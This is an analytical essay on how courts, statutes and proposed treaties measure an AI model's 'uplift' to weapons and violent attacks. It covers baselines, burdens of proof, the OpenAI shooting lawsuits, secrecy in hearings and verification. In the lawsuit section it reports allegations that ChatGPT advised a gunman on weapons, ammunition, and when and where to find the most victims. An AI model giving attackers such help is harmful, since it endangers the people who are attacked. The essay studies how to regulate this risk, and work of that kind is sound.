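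Victims would say that this makes their case easier. If one person poisons a traveller's water and another empties the bottle before he drinks, so that he dies of thirst, lawyers can disagree about who killed him. But a poisoner whose dose killed the victim cannot defend himself by pointing to a second poisoner waiting outside. Victims would argue that a developer likewise cannot point to help the attacker could have got elsewhere. The developer would reply that it killed nobody and only supplied help to a criminal, so the victim still has to show that the help made a difference. That reply has some force if the model only supplied facts that anyone could look up, but much less if it coached the attacker through his mistakes.

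The AI statutes SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both refer to whether a model "will materially contribute" to deaths or damage, which is a looser phrase than "caused". In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a law about deaths that "result from" a drug required but-for causation, and noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. By that logic, a model could materially contribute to an attack even if the attacker might have succeeded without it. The looser phrase applies only to duties and orders under the AI statutes, so it would not lower the burden in a damages suit.

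### Expert evidence and vague wording

A jury would hear about uplift mostly from expert witnesses, and a federal judge must first decide whether their methods are reliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), an earlier ruling in the Bendectin case, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and how widely experts accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert evidence has stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

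A randomised uplift trial should pass most of these tests. Applying its result to another model or task is harder. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. An expert would have to cross several such gaps to estimate how much a 2026 model helped a real attacker from a 2025 trial with a harmless virus. An expert's rating of a model from 0 to 4 would be harder to defend, since nobody knows its error rate.

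Lawyers may also confuse a trial's 95% confidence level with the civil standard of more likely than not. A result can miss statistical significance and still make uplift more likely than not. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about a drug company's statements to investors, the Supreme Court accepted that evidence without statistical significance can still matter. But a wide range of possible values does weaken the evidence. Active Site's main result, an uplift ratio between 0.24 and 2.62, would allow a probability of causation anywhere from zero to 62%.

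An emergency order avoids some of these obstacles because agencies are generally not bound by the courts' rules on expert evidence. The Secretary could rely on a benchmark or a confidential expert rating that a court would not let a jury consider, as long as the final explanation was reasonable.

Developers might also argue that the statutes are too vague to enforce. The US Constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts apply this rule more strictly to criminal laws than to business regulations. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate the risk posed by an imaginary typical version of a crime. The Court distinguished this from laws that apply a word such as "substantial" to what a person actually did.

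A comparison clause compares a model's real output with what a partly imaginary person could do without the model. SB 53 is probably safe from a vagueness challenge, since its penalties are civil and its exclusion concerns information that a court can inspect. The FRONTIER Act includes prison terms of up to ten years, but only for people who wilfully violate an emergency order or cause someone else to do so. The order has to name the model and describe what is dangerous about it, so by then the developer knows what it must not do. A criminal law against releasing a model with "significant uplift" would be much easier to challenge if it gave no number or baseline.

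### The hydrogen bomb article

Whichever side has the burden of proof, a developer that relies on public availability will want to show the court where the dangerous information has already been published. In March 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The magazine's lawyers pointed to published material, including an encyclopedia article by the physicist Edward Teller.

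Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might let a medium-sized country "move faster in developing a hydrogen weapon". In modern terms, he found that the article could give uplift to a state, even though much of its content was public. He also accepted that arranging scattered facts could add to the danger. SB 53's phrase "substantially similar form" allows for the same argument.

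The two sides argued largely in secret about what information was public. The government filed classified statements that the magazine's lawyers could read only with security clearances. The magazine's best evidence was also the most dangerous to show in open court, because a list of which published claims were correct would have helped a bomb designer tell good guesses from bad ones.

A researcher then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's nuclear laboratory. Officials removed the report, which they had declassified by mistake. Warren refused to lift his order because he did not think the mistake had made the information truly public. SB 53 has no exception for accidental releases, so a developer could cite a document on an open shelf if it contained substantially the same information as a model's output.

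In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of the same design. The government dropped the suit the next day because the information was now public, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled in *United States v. Progressive* on what counts as public, but the case showed how quickly a third party's release can end a suit that depends on a baseline that shifts as information becomes public.

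To compare a chatbot's answers with public sources, each side in an AI case would also have to put the answers next to the sources that confirm them. If the case involved a biological weapon, the court file might become a better guide to making one than any single source in it.

### The suits against OpenAI

Victims' families have sued OpenAI over violence in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part, and in June 2026 Florida became the first state to follow them. None of these suits was brought under a statute with a comparison clause. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The complaint cites a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman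 on the type of gun and ammunition, and on when and where he would find the most victims.

Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. As Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Assisting violence, or failing to discourage it, is one of several examples of the alleged harm. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

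A deception claim doesn't need a baseline. A state has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, and they could be misleading even if every rival's chatbot was equally dangerous. This may be one reason state lawyers lead with the deception claim. Uplift matters more to the negligence claims, where the states or victims must connect ChatGPT to the shootings.

OpenAI has used the public-availability argument, at least outside court. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that ChatGPT gave the Florida gunman facts that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". He also denied that it had encouraged anything illegal. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports a slightly different argument in court, where OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for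 criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI has also said that it could not have known what the gunman planned. One victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

If a court accepted that facts alone cannot create liability, nobody would have to measure uplift. The victims' best answer is that choosing the time and place for an attack is advice, even if opening hours and campus maps are public. But people have committed many shootings without AI, so the technical uplift is likely to be small, and a ratio above two would be hard to show.

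The families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have a claim that mostly avoids the problem of proving uplift. The shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 and did not tell the police. If OpenAI had a duty to warn them, the relevant comparison is with what would have happened if it had done so, and it does not matter what she could have learned from a search engine. OpenAI denies that it had such a duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) says the company compares the duty to a psychotherapist's obligation when a patient threatens an identifiable person, and argues that it does not apply to a chatbot's developer.

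The same filing contains rare evidence about whether users switch to other AI tools when refused. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times. After a run of cautious answers, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). This supports the view that a determined user who is refused will go elsewhere, but it is one case, described by the defendant, and it does not show whether other tools helped her.

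No judge appears to have ruled yet on whether public availability is a defence, and the rulings so far are procedural. In September, a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Florida asked for an emergency order to halt the development of OpenAI's models (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, 2026). No court appears to have decided that request. Florida courts normally grant such orders only to a party that shows a substantial likelihood of winning, a heavier burden than the FRONTIER Act would put on the Secretary of Commerce.

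### Presumptions and shifted burdens

A legislature could make uplift easier to prove by telling courts what to presume. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, for example, lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. A person whose injury matches the list does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can still win by proving another cause. An AI law could similarly presume uplift if more than 10% of novices completed a standard laboratory task with the model, and let the developer rebut this with a controlled trial.

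The list would spare the state from running an uplift trial on every model. But it would need regular updates, and a developer whose model helped users no more than ordinary search would have to pay for a trial to prove it.

Courts could also presume that an attacker would not have switched to another chatbot. Many courts already presume that a consumer would have followed a proper safety warning if the manufacturer had given one, because nobody can prove what an injured person would have read. Consumers have good reason to follow warnings, so the presumption is more realistic for them than for people seeking a weapon, who have good reason to switch.

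Another option is to make the developer disprove uplift. The usual argument is that the developer has the model, the test results and the chat logs. British Columbia's attorney general complained of this unequal access to evidence when the province sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had declined to give the province the shooter's conversations.

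California courts have shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own violations left plaintiffs without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although the law required either a lifeguard or a warning sign. Nobody saw how they died, and a lifeguard would have been a witness. The court made the hotel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths. A developer that skipped a required test or deleted its logs would be in much the same position.

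Shifting the burden in every case would go much further. Today's trials are so small that their results are often compatible with both no uplift and a doubling, so neither side can prove its case and whichever side carries the burden loses. Putting the burden on the developer would therefore mean classifying many harmless models as dangerous, while putting it on the regulator would mean missing some dangerous ones. Misclassifying a harmless model may be acceptable when the consequence is a temporary order to keep safeguards on. Missing a dangerous one may be acceptable when the alternative is to risk wrongly imposing a prison sentence or ruinous damages.

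Courts could make the choice of baseline less decisive by awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation. Some American states already do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. If an attack did $100 million of damage, the developer in the example would pay $71 million with the tools of 2021 as the baseline and $18 million with the best open-weight model. Under the ordinary rule, it would pay the full $100 million or nothing. The baseline would still matter a great deal, but a small error in measuring it would change the award only slightly.

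### Closed hearings

None of these rules removes the need to show a court hazardous material, though a judge can seal part of the record. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all the chat logs in the Tumbler Ridge suits, partly because the press had already described many of them. But she withheld conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons, and told the parties to propose a narrow way of filing them under seal.

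The same approach could work for a dispute about uplift, with some additions. Lawyers and experts on both sides would need access to the sealed material so that the developer could test the government's claims. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer everything the Secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified evidence, so the Secretary might leave out the best intelligence on what terrorists can already obtain. A judge could also appoint a neutral scientist to search for public equivalents of the model's answers and report how closely they matched, without listing them.

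Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch, and it can hide the baseline from other developers who need to know what the law requires. A judge could largely avoid both problems by publishing the baseline, the success rates and the uplift, and sealing only the instructions and the sources that confirm them.

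## Uplift tests in treaties and before international bodies

Like a comparison clause, several proposed international rules depend on how much a model adds to what people could already do. But no international court or agency can order an AI developer to hand over chat logs and punish it for refusing, as a federal judge can with OpenAI.

### The words in international texts

The best-known early wording came from scientists rather than governments. Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a list of red lines at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that an AI system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction.

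"Increase" makes this a test of uplift, but the statement gives no baseline and no number for "substantially". "Actors" includes governments as well as terrorists. "Design" does not cover a novice who grows a known virus with a model's help, but the same sentence also mentions violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which would probably cover that novice. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, contains the statement from the group's next meeting, in Venice, which has developers give this proof to their own country's authorities. Two countries could therefore apply the same red line with different baselines.

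Governments came closest to an uplift test that May. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. "Assist" is less clearly comparative than "increase the ability", because a model can assist someone who could have got the same help elsewhere. A developer could still argue that such help is not "meaningful". The statement refers to a model's capability "without appropriate mitigations", so safeguards would not count in its favour. China did not sign the statement.

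The ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published that month, advised governments and companies to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with "appropriate base cases", which someone would still have to choose.

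In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but does not endorse any particular wording. Its supporters include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Z.ai, which later released the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

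*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the campaign's workshops have converged on six areas, including "CBRN uplift" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). That label restores the comparison but doesn't specify the baseline, the threshold or whose ability matters. Negotiators would also have few national rules to copy. The study found that middle powers mostly regulate how people use AI. It counted 19 instances of rules aimed at capabilities, all from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India.

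The two leading AI powers have agreed on much less. President Trump and President Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), although their governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). With less than a month left before the campaign's deadline, no government appears to have proposed a treaty that defines danger by uplift.

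### Drafts that need no baseline

The pledge on military decisions concerns conduct, so nobody needs a control group to tell whether a country has broken it. The same is true of a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, one of the Global Call's examples.

Some proposals would ban certain kinds of AI output. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025. One red line they discussed would forbid AI systems to produce information or instructions that "can assist malicious actors in developing CBRN weapons". Read literally, this would stop a chatbot from repeating a chemistry textbook. Drafters want a comparison with what people can do without the AI to avoid this problem. For manipulation, the same report recommends uplift studies that compare people alone, people with AI, and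 AI alone.

Other proposals limit the development of powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is the same in every country and does not depend on what a search engine can find. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained on virology data could help a terrorist while staying far below the limit.

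The limit would also need revision as developers learned to get more from the same computing power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about superintelligence, describes many of its numbers as guesses that need further study. It notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

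| Text | Operative words or rule | Does it compare? |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | "substantially increase the ability of actors" | Yes, with no stated baseline |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "meaningfully assist non-state actors" | Arguable |
| Red-lines workshops, 2026 | "CBRN uplift" | Yes, with no stated baseline |
| London experts, 2025 | No outputs that can assist weapons development | No |
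| Superintelligence treaty drafts | No superintelligence or large-scale training | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | No |

Governments can still disagree about a rule that drops the comparison with a baseline. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, support is growing for banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest, according to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security*. Governments still disagree about which weapons belong in which group.

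### Available to the public of which country

A domestic law can treat "the public" as the people of one country. A treaty has to cover people who read different languages, have different internet connections and can use different AI models. Suppose 17% of novices succeed at the laboratory task with a new model in each of three invented countries:

| Country | Help that novices already have | Success without the new model | What the model adds |
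|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast internet and technical writing in their own language | 6% | 11 points |
| B | Slow internet and little technical writing they can read | 2% | 15 points |
| C | A capable open-weight model that most people use | 14% | 3 points |

A ten-point threshold would cover the model in A and B but not in C. If the treaty used the average of the three baselines, 7.3%, the uplift would be 9.7 points and the treaty would not cover the model. If the treaty covered any model that crossed the threshold in at least one country, country B's baseline would in effect determine coverage for everyone, and a good translation program might count as dangerous. Attackers can also cross borders or use software to appear to be elsewhere, so a national average may be a poor measure of what a determined terrorist can get.

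The choice of baseline would also determine which countries have obligations. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. An AI baseline could have the same effect. If it included the best model on sale anywhere, and so moved as models improved, only the leading country could exceed it, and a country three months behind would have no duties. Under a pre-AI baseline, the best models of both countries would be covered. China therefore has a reason to prefer the moving baseline while American models are ahead, and would have a reason to prefer the pre-AI baseline if Chinese models overtook them.

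### Evidence that nobody has to hand over

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so it could not hear a case against OpenAI or Z.ai. It can ask a government for documents but cannot force the government to produce them. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal.

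The same case offers some help to a state that lacks evidence. Mines in Albanian waters had badly damaged two British warships, and the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the area. A state harmed by an attack might similarly ask a court to infer uplift from recovered chat logs and public tests if the developer's government refused to provide better evidence. This would not help a state stop a model before an attack.

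The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, because talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including the United States and China, have a veto. Russia did so in 2022, when it accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against it and ten abstained. A complaint about the uplift from an American or Chinese model would go to the same council.

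Evidence from a distance can mislead. Lewis gives the example of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Judging an AI model from satellite images of a data centre would be even harder, because the images cannot show what the model tells its users.

Direct evidence that a company's model gives little uplift is dangerous to share. The company's government might have to reveal what its spies know about terrorists' other sources of help and let a rival test the model without safeguards. Companies could also object that the tests expose trade secrets, a concern that participants at the London meeting raised about AI transparency in general.

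Chemical weapons inspectors have a partial answer to the secrecy problem. Their instruments can run in a "blinded" mode that identifies only chemicals on an agreed list, so the inspectors do not learn a factory's other secrets. An AI version could run a sealed test on the developer's own computers and release only the score. Inspectors would also need to know that the developer had not substituted a weaker model. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters could show that the tested copy matched the one in use without revealing the parameters, provided the inspectors could check both copies.

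If open-weight models count towards the baseline, a government could also change the result without altering the evidence, by publishing such a model or allowing a company to do so. If novices everywhere then had the same help as those in country C, the new model's uplift would fall to three points, even in countries that had opposed the release. A treaty could exclude models whose release broke its rules, so that no state benefited from its own violation. It would still need a rule for releases from countries that never joined, and for lawful releases just below the threshold.

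### Weapons defined by purpose

The chemical and biological weapons conventions avoid these comparisons by defining weapons mainly by purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and their types and quantities must fit those purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

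Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended purpose. A waterworks can legally store tonnes of chlorine, but a militia that fills barrels with it to drop on a town has a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is easy to buy and the militia's enemies may have plenty. Nobody has to estimate how many people the militia could have killed without it. The purpose criterion also covers newly invented poisons.

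The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids countries to assist anyone "in any way" with prohibited activities, with no exception for help available elsewhere. Several participants at the London meeting wanted to apply such bans to AI through court rulings instead of negotiating a new treaty. This approach could succeed against a government that knowingly supplied a chatbot to poisoners, but it would be much harder to use against a company that sold a general chatbot for homework and programming, because the company never intended to help with a weapon.

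The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has the same limit. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so an army may keep a rangefinder that can also blind people. A similar AI treaty would ban a model built to design nerve agents but allow a more capable general-purpose model. Negotiators could narrow this gap by borrowing the test of types and quantities. Under that test, a company that trained a biology model extensively on ways to make viruses more contagious might have to show that its medical customers needed that ability. But a general-purpose model could learn the same material from ordinary scientific papers, and an uplift test would cover it whatever its developer intended.

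### Proving what would have happened anyway

Climate policy has already tested an international rule that depends on a comparison with an imagined alternative. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, created by the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. The reductions had to be "additional to any that would occur in the absence of" the project. The basic calculation was:

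credits = emissions expected without the project − emissions with the project

A wind farm that investors would have built anyway should have earned nothing. To show that a project was additional, its developer usually followed these steps:

1. List the realistic and legal alternatives.
2. Show that the project would be financially unattractive without credits, or that it faced some other serious barrier.
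3. Show that similar projects were not already common in the area.

The developer hired an accredited auditor to check the case, and a ten-member executive board under the UN climate convention made the final decision. The board registered more than 7,800 projects.

Later studies found that the test often failed. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a 2016 report for the European Commission, the Öko-Institut, a German research organisation, judged that 85% of the projects it covered and 73% of the potential credits for 2013–2020 were unlikely to represent additional and accurately measured reductions. Only 2% of the projects and 7% of the credits were highly likely to do so.

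In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues looked for wind farms in India that received carbon credits even though investors had built less profitable farms without them. At least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that would very likely have gone ahead anyway.

The project developers had the best information and a reason to exaggerate the baseline, since higher expected emissions meant more credits. The buyers also wanted plentiful credits, and the auditors depended on the developers for work. An AI developer would likewise benefit from a high baseline.

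Governments could also influence the comparison. In 2009, the board rejected ten Chinese wind farms amid suspicions that officials had lowered the guaranteed price of wind power to make the projects look unprofitable without credits. The board also worried that countries would delay green policies to keep their projects eligible, so it let developers ignore policies favouring clean technology if governments had adopted them after November 2001. Fixing the baseline in this way removed the reason to delay, but it also allowed credits for projects that a newer subsidy had already made profitable.

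Uplift is easier to measure than additionality in one respect, because researchers can give a control group only the baseline tools, while nobody can rerun India's recent history without carbon credits. The mechanism's record is therefore a stronger warning against letting interested parties supply the evidence than against comparing outcomes with a baseline. Its successor under the Paris Agreement requires baselines below business as usual, to make excess credits less likely. An AI treaty could similarly set its baseline below the best estimate, which would mean regulating some harmless models to miss fewer dangerous ones.

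### A shared reference set

Negotiators could reduce disputes by listing the tools that count as the baseline. A treaty secretariat might keep archived textbooks and web pages, a translation program and perhaps some named open-weight models, and every country would measure uplift against that collection. Anterola and colleagues similarly want companies to share a minimum threshold and a way to measure it. They found that of three leading developers, only Google DeepMind specified a comparison in its hacking threshold ("without generative AI"). OpenAI specified none, and Anthropic no longer had a hacking threshold.

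A new open-weight model would not change the list until the treaty's members voted to add it. But they would have to agree on whether the list should include any AI, how often to revise it, and whether a textbook counts for a novice who cannot read its language.

Revising an international list can be slow. After a former Russian spy was poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added that family of chemicals to their control lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning. Novichok was already illegal as a weapon during that time because the general purpose criterion covered it. If an uplift treaty's reference set went out of date, the treaty would have no such fallback unless it also contained a ban based on purpose.

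### A standing expert panel

A panel could deal with questions that a list cannot settle, such as whether a model's coaching differs enough from a published protocol. It could also update the reference set and explain its reasons. Countries would still argue about who sits on the panel and whether it may see secret evidence. Requiring consensus would give every government a veto, while under majority voting the outvoted governments might ignore the findings.

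In 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty organisation's experts identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The experts later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, but Russia and the Syrian government of the time rejected the findings. A finding about uplift would be easier to reject, because it would concern a difference between two success rates rather than an attack that had already happened.

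Participants at the London meeting discussed a system in which governments set acceptable levels of risk and license private organisations to check whether companies comply. These organisations might work faster than a panel nominated by diplomats, but they would be in the same position as the carbon auditors if developers chose and paid them. Instead, a levy on all developers could fund the checks, and the secretariat could assign each auditor.

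### Joint trials

If several countries ran a trial together, no single country could design it to suit its own companies. The Seoul ministers planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes, and noted the need for methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. In 2025, institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages, but they examined the models' answers and did not measure how much the models helped people.

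An international uplift trial would be very large. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes about 430 people in each of two groups, so a trial whose result had to hold separately in five languages would need about 4,300 people. They would spend about 670,000 hours in total in the laboratory if the trial followed the schedule of Active Site's laboratory trial. Combining the languages would require fewer participants but could hide a large effect in one of them.

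Countries would also dispute who counts as a novice. Gupta and colleagues found that companies' safety policies largely require participants in an uplift study to be non-experts, but a school leaver in one country may have had more laboratory practice than a science graduate in another. Somebody would also have to supply the model without its safeguards. The developer's government might refuse, and rival governments might suspect that they had received a weakened version.

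### Agreed benchmark proxies

The cheapest option is to ban or restrict any model that exceeds an agreed score on a standard test. Each country could run the test in its own territory without recruiting participants, and the release of another model would not change the limit.

The main dispute would be over what score indicates dangerous uplift. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number, so negotiators would probably bargain over one. OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on a written test, but novices with access to it and other models later showed no clear gain in the laboratory. The test questions would also have to stay secret, and a country that helped write them would know more about the test than the others.

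Anterola and colleagues suggest a different measure for AI that speeds up AI research. Regulators would establish the normal rate of AI progress and look for a model that breaks the trend. This needs no control group, but countries would have to agree on which years are normal and whether to keep updating the trend.

A benchmark also doesn't account for how a developer releases a model. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a factor that is one for a model the public can use through a company's servers, less than one if access is restricted, and possibly more than one for open weights. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so China's negotiators would have a reason to argue for a factor close to one for open weights. American negotiators would have a reason to argue for a higher factor, because American companies keep their best models closed.
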